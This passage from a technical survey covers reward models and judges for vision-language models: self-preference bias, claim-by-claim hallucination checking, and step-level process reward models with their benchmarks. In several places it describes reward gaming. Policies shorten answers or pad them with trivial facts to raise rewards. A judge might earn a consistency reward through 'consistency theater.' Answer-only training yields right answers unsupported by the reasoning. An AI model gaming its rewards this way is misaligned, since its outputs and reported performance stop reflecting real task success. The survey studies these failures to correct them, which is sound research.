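| Average of four open judges | 46.7 | 49.0 |

Both OpenAI judges were more lenient towards the OpenAI model's wrong answers, and both Gemini judges towards the Gemini model's, as would be expected if judges favoured their own family. But with only 50 wrong answers by Gemini 3 Flash, the difference between the columns for each judge has a standard error of about 8 points, and the two sets of wrong answers come from partly different questions. Shared mistakes could also explain the pattern here.

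#### Reducing self-preference

Koyama and colleagues reduce the bias by combining the scores of several judges, choosing the judges and their weights by how well the combination predicts human ratings. A combination of five models gave the 12 models' captions standardised scores between −0.90 and 0.67, much closer to zero than the scores most of the models gave their own captions. It agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one captioning benchmark (56.4 against 56.1 on a rank correlation scaled to 100) and slightly worse on another (59.0 against 61.5).

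Running five judges during reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. A single judge from an unrelated family is a precaution that takes less, but developers can't always tell which models are related. For example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other's captions, although they come from different companies. The researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

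## Checking an answer claim by claim

A verifier that checks each claim in an answer against the image should be less influenced by a fluent explanation elsewhere in the answer. Checking claims has reduced hallucination in several experiments, but much of the gain seems to come from more accurate labels, not from word-level feedback to the policy about its errors.

### One false claim in five

Suppose a policy describes the park photo in five claims: there is a bench, it is green, a tree stands behind it, a path runs past it, and an inscription on it names the park. Only the last claim is false.

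An overall judge might give this description 0.6. If the other descriptions in its GRPO group average 0.7, training makes all of its words less likely, including the four true claims, whereas an average of 0.5 makes them all more likely, including the invented inscription. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* identifies this weakness in rewards for whole responses, which credit every token equally.

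The policy can still learn from such scores. If the judge detects the error, descriptions with the inscription will score lower on average than those without it, and the effects on the true claims will partly cancel out. But this takes many samples, and it fails if one false claim barely changes the overall score.

Claim labels for the same description would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Segment labels would mark the clause about the inscription, and token labels would mark individual words. Developers can add the labels up into one reward for the whole description, which may be more accurate than an overall rating, or keep them separate and discourage mainly the false words. Papers call both approaches fine-grained, but only separate labels give the policy the location of the error.

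### Adding up claims without rewarding short answers

The simplest rule subtracts a point for each false claim. The five-claim description scores −1, but "There is a bench" scores 0, and so does an empty answer. Rewarding the share of true claims also favors the shorter answer, since the full description gets 0.8 and the one-claim answer gets 1. Under either rule, a policy can raise its reward by leaving out claims that might be false.

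A rule that also rewards true claims avoids this. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one costs $\lambda$ points, adding a claim that is true with probability $q$ changes the expected reward by

$$q - \lambda(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, it pays to add any claim that is more likely true than false. With $\lambda = 4$, the claim must be at least 80% likely. This rule has the opposite weakness, because a policy can collect points by listing trivial facts.

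Other methods measure what an answer leaves out. *SARGO* (2026) rewards the policy for keeping and adding to the set of objects that its initial version mentioned, and checks for very short or repetitive answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write long captions, compares each caption with a reference caption of the same image. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lists the differences and checks each one against the image. Either caption can be wrong, and leaving out a detail can count as an error.

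The judge grades the severity of each error, and the three grades have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If there are $D$ differences, $E_A$ is the weighted sum of the policy's errors and $E_B$ that of the reference caption's errors, the two possible rewards are

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6D}, \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6D}$$

Suppose the captions differ in five places. The policy's only error is the invented inscription, with a weight of 1.6, and the reference has two minor errors with a weight of 1 each. Then $R_{\text{actor}} = 0.8$ and $R_{\text{rel}} = 0.525$. The relative reward is above one half because the policy's caption has the lower weighted error. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of the maximum, so a policy can't earn a high reward by writing too little to compare. A further penalty discourages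 repeated hedging with words such as "possibly".

The severity weights determine how cautious the policy becomes. On 160 test images, training with equal weights and the relative reward produced an average of 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. The weights above reduced hallucinations to 1.60 but raised missing facts to 0.76, and a stronger set produced 1.32 and 0.92. Claim labels make it possible to measure and adjust this trade-off.

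### People correct the false segments

The first segment labels for VLMs came from people. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a reward model trained on labels for sentences and parts of sentences. The model classifies each segment at the segment's last token, so it can classify every segment of an answer in one pass.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the errors instead of just marking them. The answers came from Muffin, a VLM that the researchers then trained. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each original answer and its corrected version formed a preference pair.

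The researchers trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer. The variant uses

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

with $\gamma = 5$, so a corrected word counts five times as much as an unchanged one. $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of corrected ones, which keeps longer answers from gaining an advantage.

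Human evaluators then looked for hallucinations of any kind in 146 answers. They found them in 74.7% of the original model's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 34.8%, but that figure covers only hallucinated objects. The reduction across all kinds is about 26%. Half of the improvement came from a preliminary stage of training on ordinary short questions about images, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%.

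The extra weight on corrected words added very little. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, and the 2-point difference amounts to three answers out of 146. This makes sense because ordinary DPO already concentrates on the corrected words. The two answers in each pair are identical up to the first correction, so those words cancel out in the DPO loss. Most of the later words also match and nearly cancel out.

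Corrections also seem to be an efficient use of annotators' time. After training on 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as after training on roughly ten times as many comparisons of whole answers from LLaVA-RLHF. But those comparisons used another model's answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of marking segments.

### Models check the claims

Human corrections are expensive, so later methods used models to check answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split each answer into separate factual claims and turn them into yes-or-no questions. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, then answers each question from the image. A claim is rejected if the VLM gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

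The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one in each pair. Because this rule favours short answers, the researchers discarded pairs whose preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with DPO in four rounds, using new answers to 4,000 prompts in each round.

After training, the share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on a test that covers only common objects. When people checked a broader set of answers for every kind of hallucination, the share with at least one fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

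Results also depended on who wrote the answers. In RLAIF-V, the policy writes both answers in each pair, so they have the same style. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with human-written corrections from the RLHF-V data, the rate of object hallucination rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the corrections were more accurate. They suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns for the policy to learn. Scalar judges learn similar text shortcuts from pairs with planted errors.

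The trained policy can also score its own answers in Best-of-N selection. DPO implicitly defines a reward for an answer, which depends on how much more probable the answer has become during training. This reward is a sum over tokens, and it favoured short answers. With 64 samples per prompt, the selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. When the reward was divided by the number of tokens, the selected answers were instead 3.9 words longer on average.

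### Rewards for parts of an answer

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) keeps labels for different types of hallucination separate, whereas RLAIF-V adds up its claim labels before training. ChatGPT extracted facts about objects' existence, attributes and relations from each part of a sentence, and LLaVA-1.5 checked them against the image. If any fact of one type failed the check, the part counted as hallucinated for that type. Jing and Du trained a separate reward model for each type and used all three in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.

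The policy gets its penalty at the end of the part that contains the error, so any description of the park after the inscription would not be penalized for that error. PPO can still pass some of the penalty back to earlier words, including the true claims before the inscription.

On MMHal-Bench, a set of questions designed to reveal hallucinations, the share of answers containing them fell from 76% for the original LLaVA-7B to 36%. In image descriptions, the share with a hallucinated object fell from 22.0% to 6.2%, but a version without any of the reinforcement learning already reached 7.0%, so the finer rewards can't explain most of that drop. The descriptions also became less than a third as long as the original model's. Jing and Du note that such measures favour short answers because they count errors but not omissions.

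More recent methods adjust the signal for individual tokens. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, the perception checker produces a mask of the tokens to penalise. *SARGO* estimates how well the image supports each token by comparing the probabilities that the policy gives its own words with and without extra information. Training then reinforces well-supported tokens more strongly in above-average answers and penalises them less in below-average ones. *SARGO* makes these adjustments only when the overall reward and a separate hallucination reward agree. If the five-claim description scored below average, "bench" would lose less probability than "inscription".

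Token rewards can also guide a model while it generates an answer. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to influence the choice of each next token. The VLM needs no further training, and unlike Best-of-N selection, the method doesn't require generating and ranking several complete answers.

### Checking claims before choosing an answer

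A pairwise judge can also check claims as part of its own reasoning. MJ1, a judge that Kumar and colleagues presented in March 2026, does this in five stages. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, compares the claims with its descriptions, evaluates both answers against a set of criteria and scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties. The descriptions come first because VLMs rely less on the image as their output gets longer. In BIRCH, the judge also writes down visual evidence before it chooses, but does so by correcting the answers.

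The prompt helped a little without any training. On 500 image-editing pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B rose from 62.4% with open-ended reasoning to 66.2% with the prompt. On 500 reasoning pairs, it rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a gain of only eight or nine pairs, which could easily be chance.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on written examples and with GRPO. A completion earns up to 0.2 for the right format, 1 for the right verdict and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, a program swaps the two answers and relabels them in the judge's existing claims and checks. It deletes the evaluation and the scores, and the judge writes these again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer in its new position. Before this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced.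 Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

Training raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 58.5% to 77.0%. The 70,000 training pairs included 38,000 on image editing, 12,000 on generated images and 20,000 from RLAIF-V. They were chosen to match the benchmark's tasks, and this overlap probably explains part of the gain. Accuracy on interleaved text and images also rose, from 57.3% to 73.5%, even though none of the pairs came from a dataset of that kind, so some of what the judge learned carried over. The researchers did not train a second judge on the same data without the claim checks, but the small effect of the prompt alone suggests that most of the 18.5-point gain came from the training.

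#### Does the consistency reward make the judge use the image?

Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained model blank images or images from other pairs. Its consistency was highest with the right images, lower with blank ones and lowest with the wrong ones. They explain that an accurate description of the wrong image contradicts the claims, while a description invented for a blank image may fit them by chance.

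The test shows that a judge using the five-stage prompt responds to the images, but it doesn't show that training with the consistency reward improves this. The accuracy results are also hard to apply to text answers, because the answers in image editing are images. A judge given only blank squares has nothing to compare, so its accuracy should fall to chance.

A judge could earn the consistency reward with a coherent account that has nothing to do with the image. The researchers call this "consistency theater" and consider it difficult but do not rule it out. The test's design makes the risk fairly clear, because the judge's earlier checks are kept when the answers are swapped. If the judge wrongly confirms the inscription in answer A, the text will list answer B's inscription as confirmed after the swap. If the judge still prefers the same answer under its new label, it earns the consistency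 reward despite the mistake. Only the reward for the correct verdict then discourages the mistake, and only if the pair's label depends on the inscription.

#### Criteria instead of claims

VL-MDR, the judge from Chen, Huang and colleagues that scores each answer on three of 21 criteria, divides up the judgement in another way. It uses the image and question to give the three criteria weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and computes

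$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

where $\sigma(s_k)$ is the score for criterion $k$, converted to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose object location has a weight of 0.5, attributes 0.3 and scene 0.2, and an answer scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 on them. Its reward is 0.62. The weights don't depend on the answer, so both answers in a pair face the same standard.

Narrower criteria improved the judge's accuracy. The full version scored 70.8% on VL-RewardBench. The judge scored 68.7% with 21 criteria but no labels for them, and 67.1% with labels for only seven broad criteria. Three VLMs produced the labels. Many of these added little information, because in 64% of the initial 414,000 pairs the preferences on all three selected criteria matched the overall preference.

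The more detailed judge was no more useful for training. When Chen, Huang and colleagues used it to choose DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the trained model scored 101.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 4.2 on MMHal-Bench. The model got the same scores when the scalar judge Skywork-VL Reward chose the pairs.

### Comparisons that vary the level of detail

A fair test of finer checking would keep the policy, the data and the judge model the same and change only the level of detail at which answers are checked. Four papers come reasonably close to this.

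*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies claim-by-claim checking to image generation. It starts with two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which matches the description. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B rated both from 0 to 10, and both scored 0.848 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. The researchers then asked the same model whether the tree partially hides the bench. The probability of "yes" was 0.914 for the correct image and 0.592 for the incorrect one.

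The specific question ranks the images correctly, but the model would still answer "yes" for the wrong image, because the probability of "yes" is 0.592. A rule that only counts rejected claims, as in RLAIF-V, would count none for either image. The example also changes both the question and the type of score, since the overall rating is a number the model writes, while the answer to the specific question is a probability.

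For training, a language model turns each prompt into a list of questions about content and image quality. The reward is the geometric mean of the average "yes" probability on the content questions and the average on the quality questions. The table compares this reward with an overall rating by the same VLM, and gives the corresponding results from the other three papers. Higher figures are better, except for hallucination.

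| Comparison | Measure | Before this training | Overall judgement | Finer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Descriptions with hallucinated objects, % | 54.5 | 53.1 | 20.6 |
| Jing and Du | Answers with hallucinations, MMHal-Bench, % | 67 | 60 | 36 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Caption quality, F1 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 71.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Match to prompt, GenEval | 79.8 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
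| Huang and colleagues, Bagel | Match to prompt, GenEval | 84.0 | 81.7 | 85.1 |

Finer checks did better than an overall judgement in every row, and in two rows the overall judgement made the policy worse. But something besides the level of detail changed in each comparison.

#### Better labels

In the RLAIF-V comparison, LLaVA-NeXT judged answers either by checking their claims or by giving each answer one overall score. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from claim checks and 66.7% of those from overall scores. Agreement meant rating the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties counted as agreement. If a third of the pairs were ties, random labels would also reach 66.7%. The overall scores may therefore have contained almost no information, which would explain why training on them hardly changed the policy.

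In both versions, DPO received only a preferred and a rejected answer, with no information about which claim had failed, so the benefit came from more accurate labels. A stronger judge can also provide such labels without splitting the answers. Pairs labelled using GPT-4V's overall ratings had 92.3% agreement and reduced hallucination to 37.9%. Pairs labelled using claim checks by a much smaller model, OmniLMM-12B, had 90.0% agreement and reduced it to 33.0%. Splitting an answer into claims therefore seems most useful when the available judge is weak.

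#### More computation and different instructions

Checking each claim also takes more computation than rating the whole answer once. RLAIF-V needs one call to split an answer into claims and another to check each claim, and AlphaGRPO needs several passes per image. A judge that rates the whole answer could use the same amount of computation to give several ratings and average them, but neither comparison includes this baseline.

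Reading probabilities also accounts for some of AlphaGRPO's gain. When Huang and colleagues reduced each answer to a plain yes or no, Bagel's GenEval score was 84.0, no better than before training but above the 81.7 with the overall rating. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the probabilities, while the specific questions kept training from lowering the score.

The FGAIF comparison also changes more than the level of detail, because it replaces three reward models with one that follows an earlier training method. The finer version has a large advantage on MMHal-Bench but a much smaller one on other tests. Hallucinated objects appeared in 6.2% of its descriptions, against 7.0% with the single reward model. GPT-4 usually grades MMHal-Bench, but Yu, Yao and colleagues found that it could not reliably detect hallucinations there because the benchmark's notes on the images are incomplete,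 so they used human evaluators instead.

#### The closest comparison

*ClaimDiff-RL* has the best-controlled test, because only the reward differed between versions. All versions started from the same Qwen3-VL-32B model, already fine-tuned on captions, and were trained with GRPO on the same 10,000 images with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. In the version that used an overall score as the reward, the judge rated each caption from 0 to 10, with or without the reference caption.

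Training on overall ratings quickly reduced hallucination, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more facts, apparently because the policy had learned to avoid errors by saying less. On a public caption benchmark, the F1 score for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 under overall ratings with the reference caption and to 31.1 without it. With the relative claim reward, it rose to 49.8.

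How the claims were combined mattered as much as checking them. The reward that counts only the policy's own errors gave an average F1 of 69.3, 1.4 points above the overall rating with a reference caption but 2.2 points below the relative claim reward. On five tests of general visual questions, it averaged 60.7%, slightly below the overall rating's 61.3%. The claim judge also writes a longer analysis and has instructions to treat hedging and repetition as errors, so some of the advantage may come from the prompt.

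Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference captions and counted the hallucinations and missing facts in the evaluation. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% correct. When GPT-5.2 did the same counting, its results correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. The finding that overall ratings lead to omissions is therefore less certain than the finding about hallucinations, although the lower scores on the public benchmark also support it.

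This experiment combines the claim rewards into one number for the whole caption, so it can't show whether a policy improves more when the reward identifies which words were wrong. Testing that would require training twice on the same claim labels, once with their sum and once with each label applied only to the words in that claim. The closest result comes from comparing weighted and ordinary DPO on the RLHF-V corrections, where the extra weight changed the outcome for three answers out of 146.

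## Scoring visual reasoning step by step

Each step in a chain of reasoning about an image builds on earlier ones, so one misreading can make all the later steps wrong. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, while a process reward model scores every step. Whether step scores help select better solutions depends on how developers label the steps and combine the scores.

### A solution with a misread graph

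*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that states the function $f(x) = x^2 + x - 6$, shows the graph of another function, $g$, and asks how many roots the two share. A root is a value of $x$ at which a function equals zero. The table shows a VLM's solution and the labels that human annotators gave its steps.

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets out to find the roots of $f$ | Neutral |
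| 2 | Factors $f$ and finds the roots −3 and 2 | Correct |
| 3 | Reads the roots of $g$ from the graph as −3 and 4 | Incorrect |
| 4 | Compares the roots and finds one in common | Incorrect |
| 5 | Gives the answer | Incorrect |

A good outcome reward model would give the whole solution a low score, while a good process reward model would give step 2 a high score and step 3 a low one.

Step 4 is harder to classify because its comparison is sound if the roots from step 3 are right, but it leads to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for a step's value, meaning its contribution to reaching the right answer, from labels for its correctness on its own. The annotators did not always follow the same rule. They marked step 4 as wrong, but in another solution they marked the addition 54 + 32 = 86 as correct, even though those were the wrong numbers to add.

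### Labelling steps without people

A program can estimate a step's value if the final answer is known. Wang, Gao and colleagues had VLMs write four solutions to each question and split each solution into at most 12 steps. From the end of every step, a model then wrote 16 continuations. The step's value is

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations with the right final answer}}{\text{all continuations}}$$

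and the step counts as correct if $mc_i$ is above zero, so one success is enough. This gave them about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps, of which about 10% were wrong.

The method can label a wrong step as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer by luck. The question about roots has three options. If each of the 16 continuations after the misread graph picked an option at random, at least one would be right with probability $1 - (2/3)^{16} \approx 0.998$. In practice, most would probably follow the misreading to the same wrong option. But even if each continuation had only a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the misread step would have a 56% chance of being labelled correct.

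When Wang, Gao and colleagues required more successful continuations to label a step correct, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25, the accuracy of the answers their judge selected fell from 41.1% to 40.0%. One likely reason is that correct steps in hard problems also have few successful continuations, so a stricter threshold mislabels more of these steps as wrong.

One of their training examples, a question asking for the date in a letter, shows how noisy the values can be. The first step only announces a plan, and one of its 16 continuations succeeded. The step that finds the date, "11/20", had nine successes, but the final step, which gives that date as the answer, had none. The same date therefore counts as correct in one step and wrong in the next, perhaps because the answer key has it in another format.

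Checking continuations also misses perception errors that don't affect the answer. If a solution misread the lowest point of the parabola but got its roots right, the continuations would still reach the correct answer, and the misread step would be labeled correct. That label is reasonable for predicting the final answer, but it trains the judge to accept a false statement about the image.

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini judge each step directly instead of using continuations to label it. On incorrect samples, o4-mini's labels agreed with the continuation-based labels only about 20% of the time. Training on o4-mini's labels produced better judges, but these judges can also learn o4-mini's misreadings.

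About 86% of the errors that o4-mini found were in perception and 14% were in reasoning. These figures probably overstate the role of perception. The solutions described the image before reasoning about it, and labelling stopped at the first error, so a reasoning mistake after a misreading never counted. In addition, nearly 90% of the faulty solutions came from one set of abstract picture puzzles. Even so, perception accounted for most of the errors in all six datasets. The lowest share was 59%, for everyday photos.

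### Combining the step scores

To choose between solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a judge scores the four steps of solution A at 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and scores every step of solution B at 0.75.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.763 | 0.750 | A |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.750 | B |
| Product | 0.231 | 0.316 | B |
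| Maximum | 0.950 | 0.750 | A |

If A's third step is a misread graph, its answer is probably wrong, and it is better to choose by the minimum or the product. But the low score may also be the judge's mistake. If a judge wrongly gives a low score to one correct step in ten, a flawless ten-step solution has a 65% chance of receiving at least one low score. Choosing by the minimum would then reject many good solutions, while the error would lower the mean only slightly.

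The mean has the opposite weakness, because easy steps can offset a bad one. Adding four trivial steps, each scored 0.95, would raise solution A's mean to 0.856 without correcting the misreading. The product penalises longer solutions. Eight steps at 0.9 each give 0.43, less than the 0.51 for three steps at 0.8 each. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) removes this penalty by using the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores.

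In Wang, Gao and colleagues' tests, choosing answers by their mean step score gave an accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for the minimum and 35.9% for the maximum. The maximum does badly because most solutions begin with a step that scores close to 1, whether or not they go wrong later. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ViLBench*, got the best results by averaging the scores of only the last two or four steps. On two benchmarks, using the last two steps instead of the final one raised accuracy by 0.41 and 0.57 points, so avoiding the maximum seems to matter much more than which of the other rules is used.

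### VisualPRM against outcome scoring and voting

VisualPRM, the judge that Wang, Gao and colleagues trained on the continuation labels, has 8 billion parameters. Given the image, the question and the solution, it predicts "+" or "−" after each step, and the probability of "+" is the step's score. It computes all the scores in a single pass, which avoids the delay of writing critiques.

The researchers compared it with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, and with an outcome judge trained on nearly the same solutions but with one label per solution. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on seven benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning. Without selection, InternVL2.5-8B scored 32.8% and MiniCPM-V2.6 scored 29.5%.

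| Policy | Selection method | 8 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Majority vote | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Outcome judge | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VisualPRM | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | Majority vote | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | Outcome judge | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | VisualPRM | 37.5 | 40.4 |

VisualPRM did best in every comparison. With InternVL2.5-8B, its lead over the outcome judge grew from 1.5 points with 8 solutions to 4.3 with 128, but with MiniCPM-V2.6 it grew only from 1.7 to 2.2. Labeling each step also gave VisualPRM about five times as many training labels from the same solutions, and averaging several scores reduces noise. Some of its advantage may come from the extra labels and the averaging rather than from finding the faulty step.

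The gains were smaller when Ong and colleagues retested VisualPRM. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy, accuracy on MathVista rose from 67.8% to 68.1%, not to the 70.3% reported in the original paper. With the 32-billion-parameter version, VisualPRM added more than 15 points on each of two sets of visual puzzles but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. The solutions in the retest had separate sections for perception and reasoning, which may have made them less like VisualPRM's training data.

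#### The human-labelled test set

To test the scores themselves, Wang, Gao and colleagues built VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps labelled by people. A judge has to find every wrong step, not just the first. Its macro F1 is the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Each F1 score combines precision (how many of the steps the judge puts in a class belong there) with recall (how many of the steps in that class it finds). Averaging the two classes means a judge can't score well by approving nearly everything. InternVL2.5-8B did roughly that, scoring 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 48.0.

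VisualPRM scored 62.0 and GPT-4o scored 60.3. *VRPRM* (2025) reports almost the same score for VisualPRM in its own test, 62.2. In *Grounding the Score*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 and EVPV-PRM, a new 7-billion-parameter judge, scored 67.5.

Such small differences mean little, partly because some of the human labels are wrong. Thirteen people labelled the steps in three days, nearly 700 steps per person per day, and the researchers reviewed about 10% of the solutions. One of the paper's examples is a question about the range of a list of house sales. The solution defines the range as the maximum minus the minimum, subtracts 81 from 97 and answers 16. All of this is right, but the labellers marked all four steps as wrong.

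### Step scores from general-purpose models

VisualPRM was trained to score steps, but developers can also prompt a VLM to do so. Tu and colleagues had seven VLMs rate each step of GPT-4o's solutions from 1 to 5 and select among up to 16 solutions to each question. For outcome scoring, they used only the score of the last step. Outcome scoring was better on four of five benchmarks, by 0.3 points on average. Step scoring was better by 1.7 points on the fifth, RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes.

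Models that were better at answering the questions also tended to be better at judging outcomes, but answering ability was almost unrelated to how well they scored steps. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven at answering, was a poor judge of both outcomes and steps. Tu and colleagues point to its tendency to overrate answers. It was also judging its own solutions, so it may have repeated its own misreadings.

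On MathVerse, selecting solutions by step score raised accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on text-dominant problems but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on problems with most of the information in the diagram. Outcome scoring had almost the same effect, so the problem is in judging diagrams, not specifically in scoring steps. Part of the loss could be because the baseline is GPT-4o's single most probable solution, which is often slightly better than randomly sampled ones.

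#### Does ViLBench need step scores?

Tu and colleagues then built ViLBench from 600 questions meant to require step scoring. They chose questions on which six of the VLMs had picked better answers using step scores than using outcome scores. The table shows average accuracy when three of these same VLMs picked among solutions from different policies.

| Policy | Outcome scoring | Step scoring |
|---|---|---|
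| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

Step scoring has a clear advantage only for GPT-4o, whose solutions the researchers had used to choose the questions. If the questions required step scoring, the advantage should have appeared with the other policies too. Much of the difference that led the researchers to choose these questions was therefore probably due to chance.

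The paper also presents ViLPRM, a 3-billion-parameter judge trained to score steps. Its average accuracy in selecting answers was 31.5%, compared with 30.2% before training. A judge can rank solutions correctly without locating the error in the wrong one. In one example, a solution used the side of a parallelogram as its height. ViLPRM correctly preferred another solution, but it gave the misread step a score of 0.758, higher than the 0.719 it gave the valid calculation that followed.

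### Which errors judges miss

In *VLRMBench*, Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested judges on particular kinds of error. They took 1,000 solutions that people had checked and used GPT-4o to insert faults such as invented objects, wrong numbers or wrong spatial relations. The benchmark has 12,634 questions in twelve tasks. In eight tasks, the judge marks the faulty steps. Two more concern outcomes. In one, the judge scores a good and a faulty solution to the same problem, and in the other it predicts from the first few steps whether the final answer will be right. In the last two tasks, the judge explains or corrects an error.

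The first three columns of the table show F1 scores, weighted towards the rarer class of step, and the last two show accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | General errors | Spatial errors | All step tasks | Better solution | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 40.8 | 62.9 | 82.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 37.9 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
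| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 26.0 | 70.7 |

The three larger models were about equally good at finding faulty steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far better at scoring the good solution above the faulty one. The scoring task counts ties as errors, so a judge that often gives both solutions the same score can fall well below 50%. Spatial errors were the hardest for every model in the table, although only 126 questions test them. Long solutions were also harder. GPT-4o's score for general errors fell from 77.8 on solutions of up to 10 steps to 68.6 on those with more than 15.

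The critique tasks compare each model's text with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-VL-72B explained errors better than GPT-4o in 74.1% of cases but corrected them better in only 15.6%, with most of the rest tied. Ruan and colleagues also gave policies a critique of their wrong answers to mathematics problems and let them try again. The 7-billion-parameter model fixed 21.0% of its wrong answers with critiques from the 72-billion-parameter model, and 7.0% with critiques from a model of its own size. A second attempt without a critique would probably have fixed some too, and the researchers did not report how many right answers a critique would have made wrong.

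#### Separating misreadings from bad reasoning

A low step score doesn't show whether the policy misread the image or reasoned badly. *Grounding the Score* therefore has the policy write out the visual fact behind each step, such as "$g$ crosses the $x$-axis at −3 and 4". A separate model extracts a list of facts from the image once, and a program measures how well the policy's facts match the list. Scores for visual steps range from −1 to 1, and a poorer match moves all of them closer to zero.

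This stops a misread graph from earning a high score, but it also reduces correct penalties. If the judge gave the misread step −0.8 and the match reduced scores to a quarter of their value, the step's score would rise to −0.2.

The method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on VisualProcessBench from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5. These judges also received the extracted facts as evidence. The facts probably account for most of the improvement, because the verdicts were either +1 or −1 and moving a score towards zero does not change its sign.

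### Right answers with reasoning that does not support them

Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning often rewards only the final answer, which a program compares with the known one. One VLM solution in VisualProcessBench gives an angle as 50°, then gives it as 20° in the next sentence and chooses 20°, which is correct. An answer-only reward would give this solution full marks.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how often a model gives a right answer that its reasoning does not support. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, then had a judge model check whether the reasoning in 2,500 test solutions led to the stated answer. Before training, these cases made up 1.7% of all solutions. After training that rewarded only the answer, they made up 6.2% of all solutions and about one in nine of the right answers. The rate was 7.0% on multiple-choice questions, where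 a model can guess, and 3.1% on open ones.

The researchers also tried three additions to the answer reward. The first was the average step score from Ong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The second was a score that gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open text-only model, gave each solution. For the third, gpt-oss-20b ranked the correct solutions to a question against one another. The table shows percentages of all test solutions.

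| Training reward | Right answer | Right but unsupported | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With step scores | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
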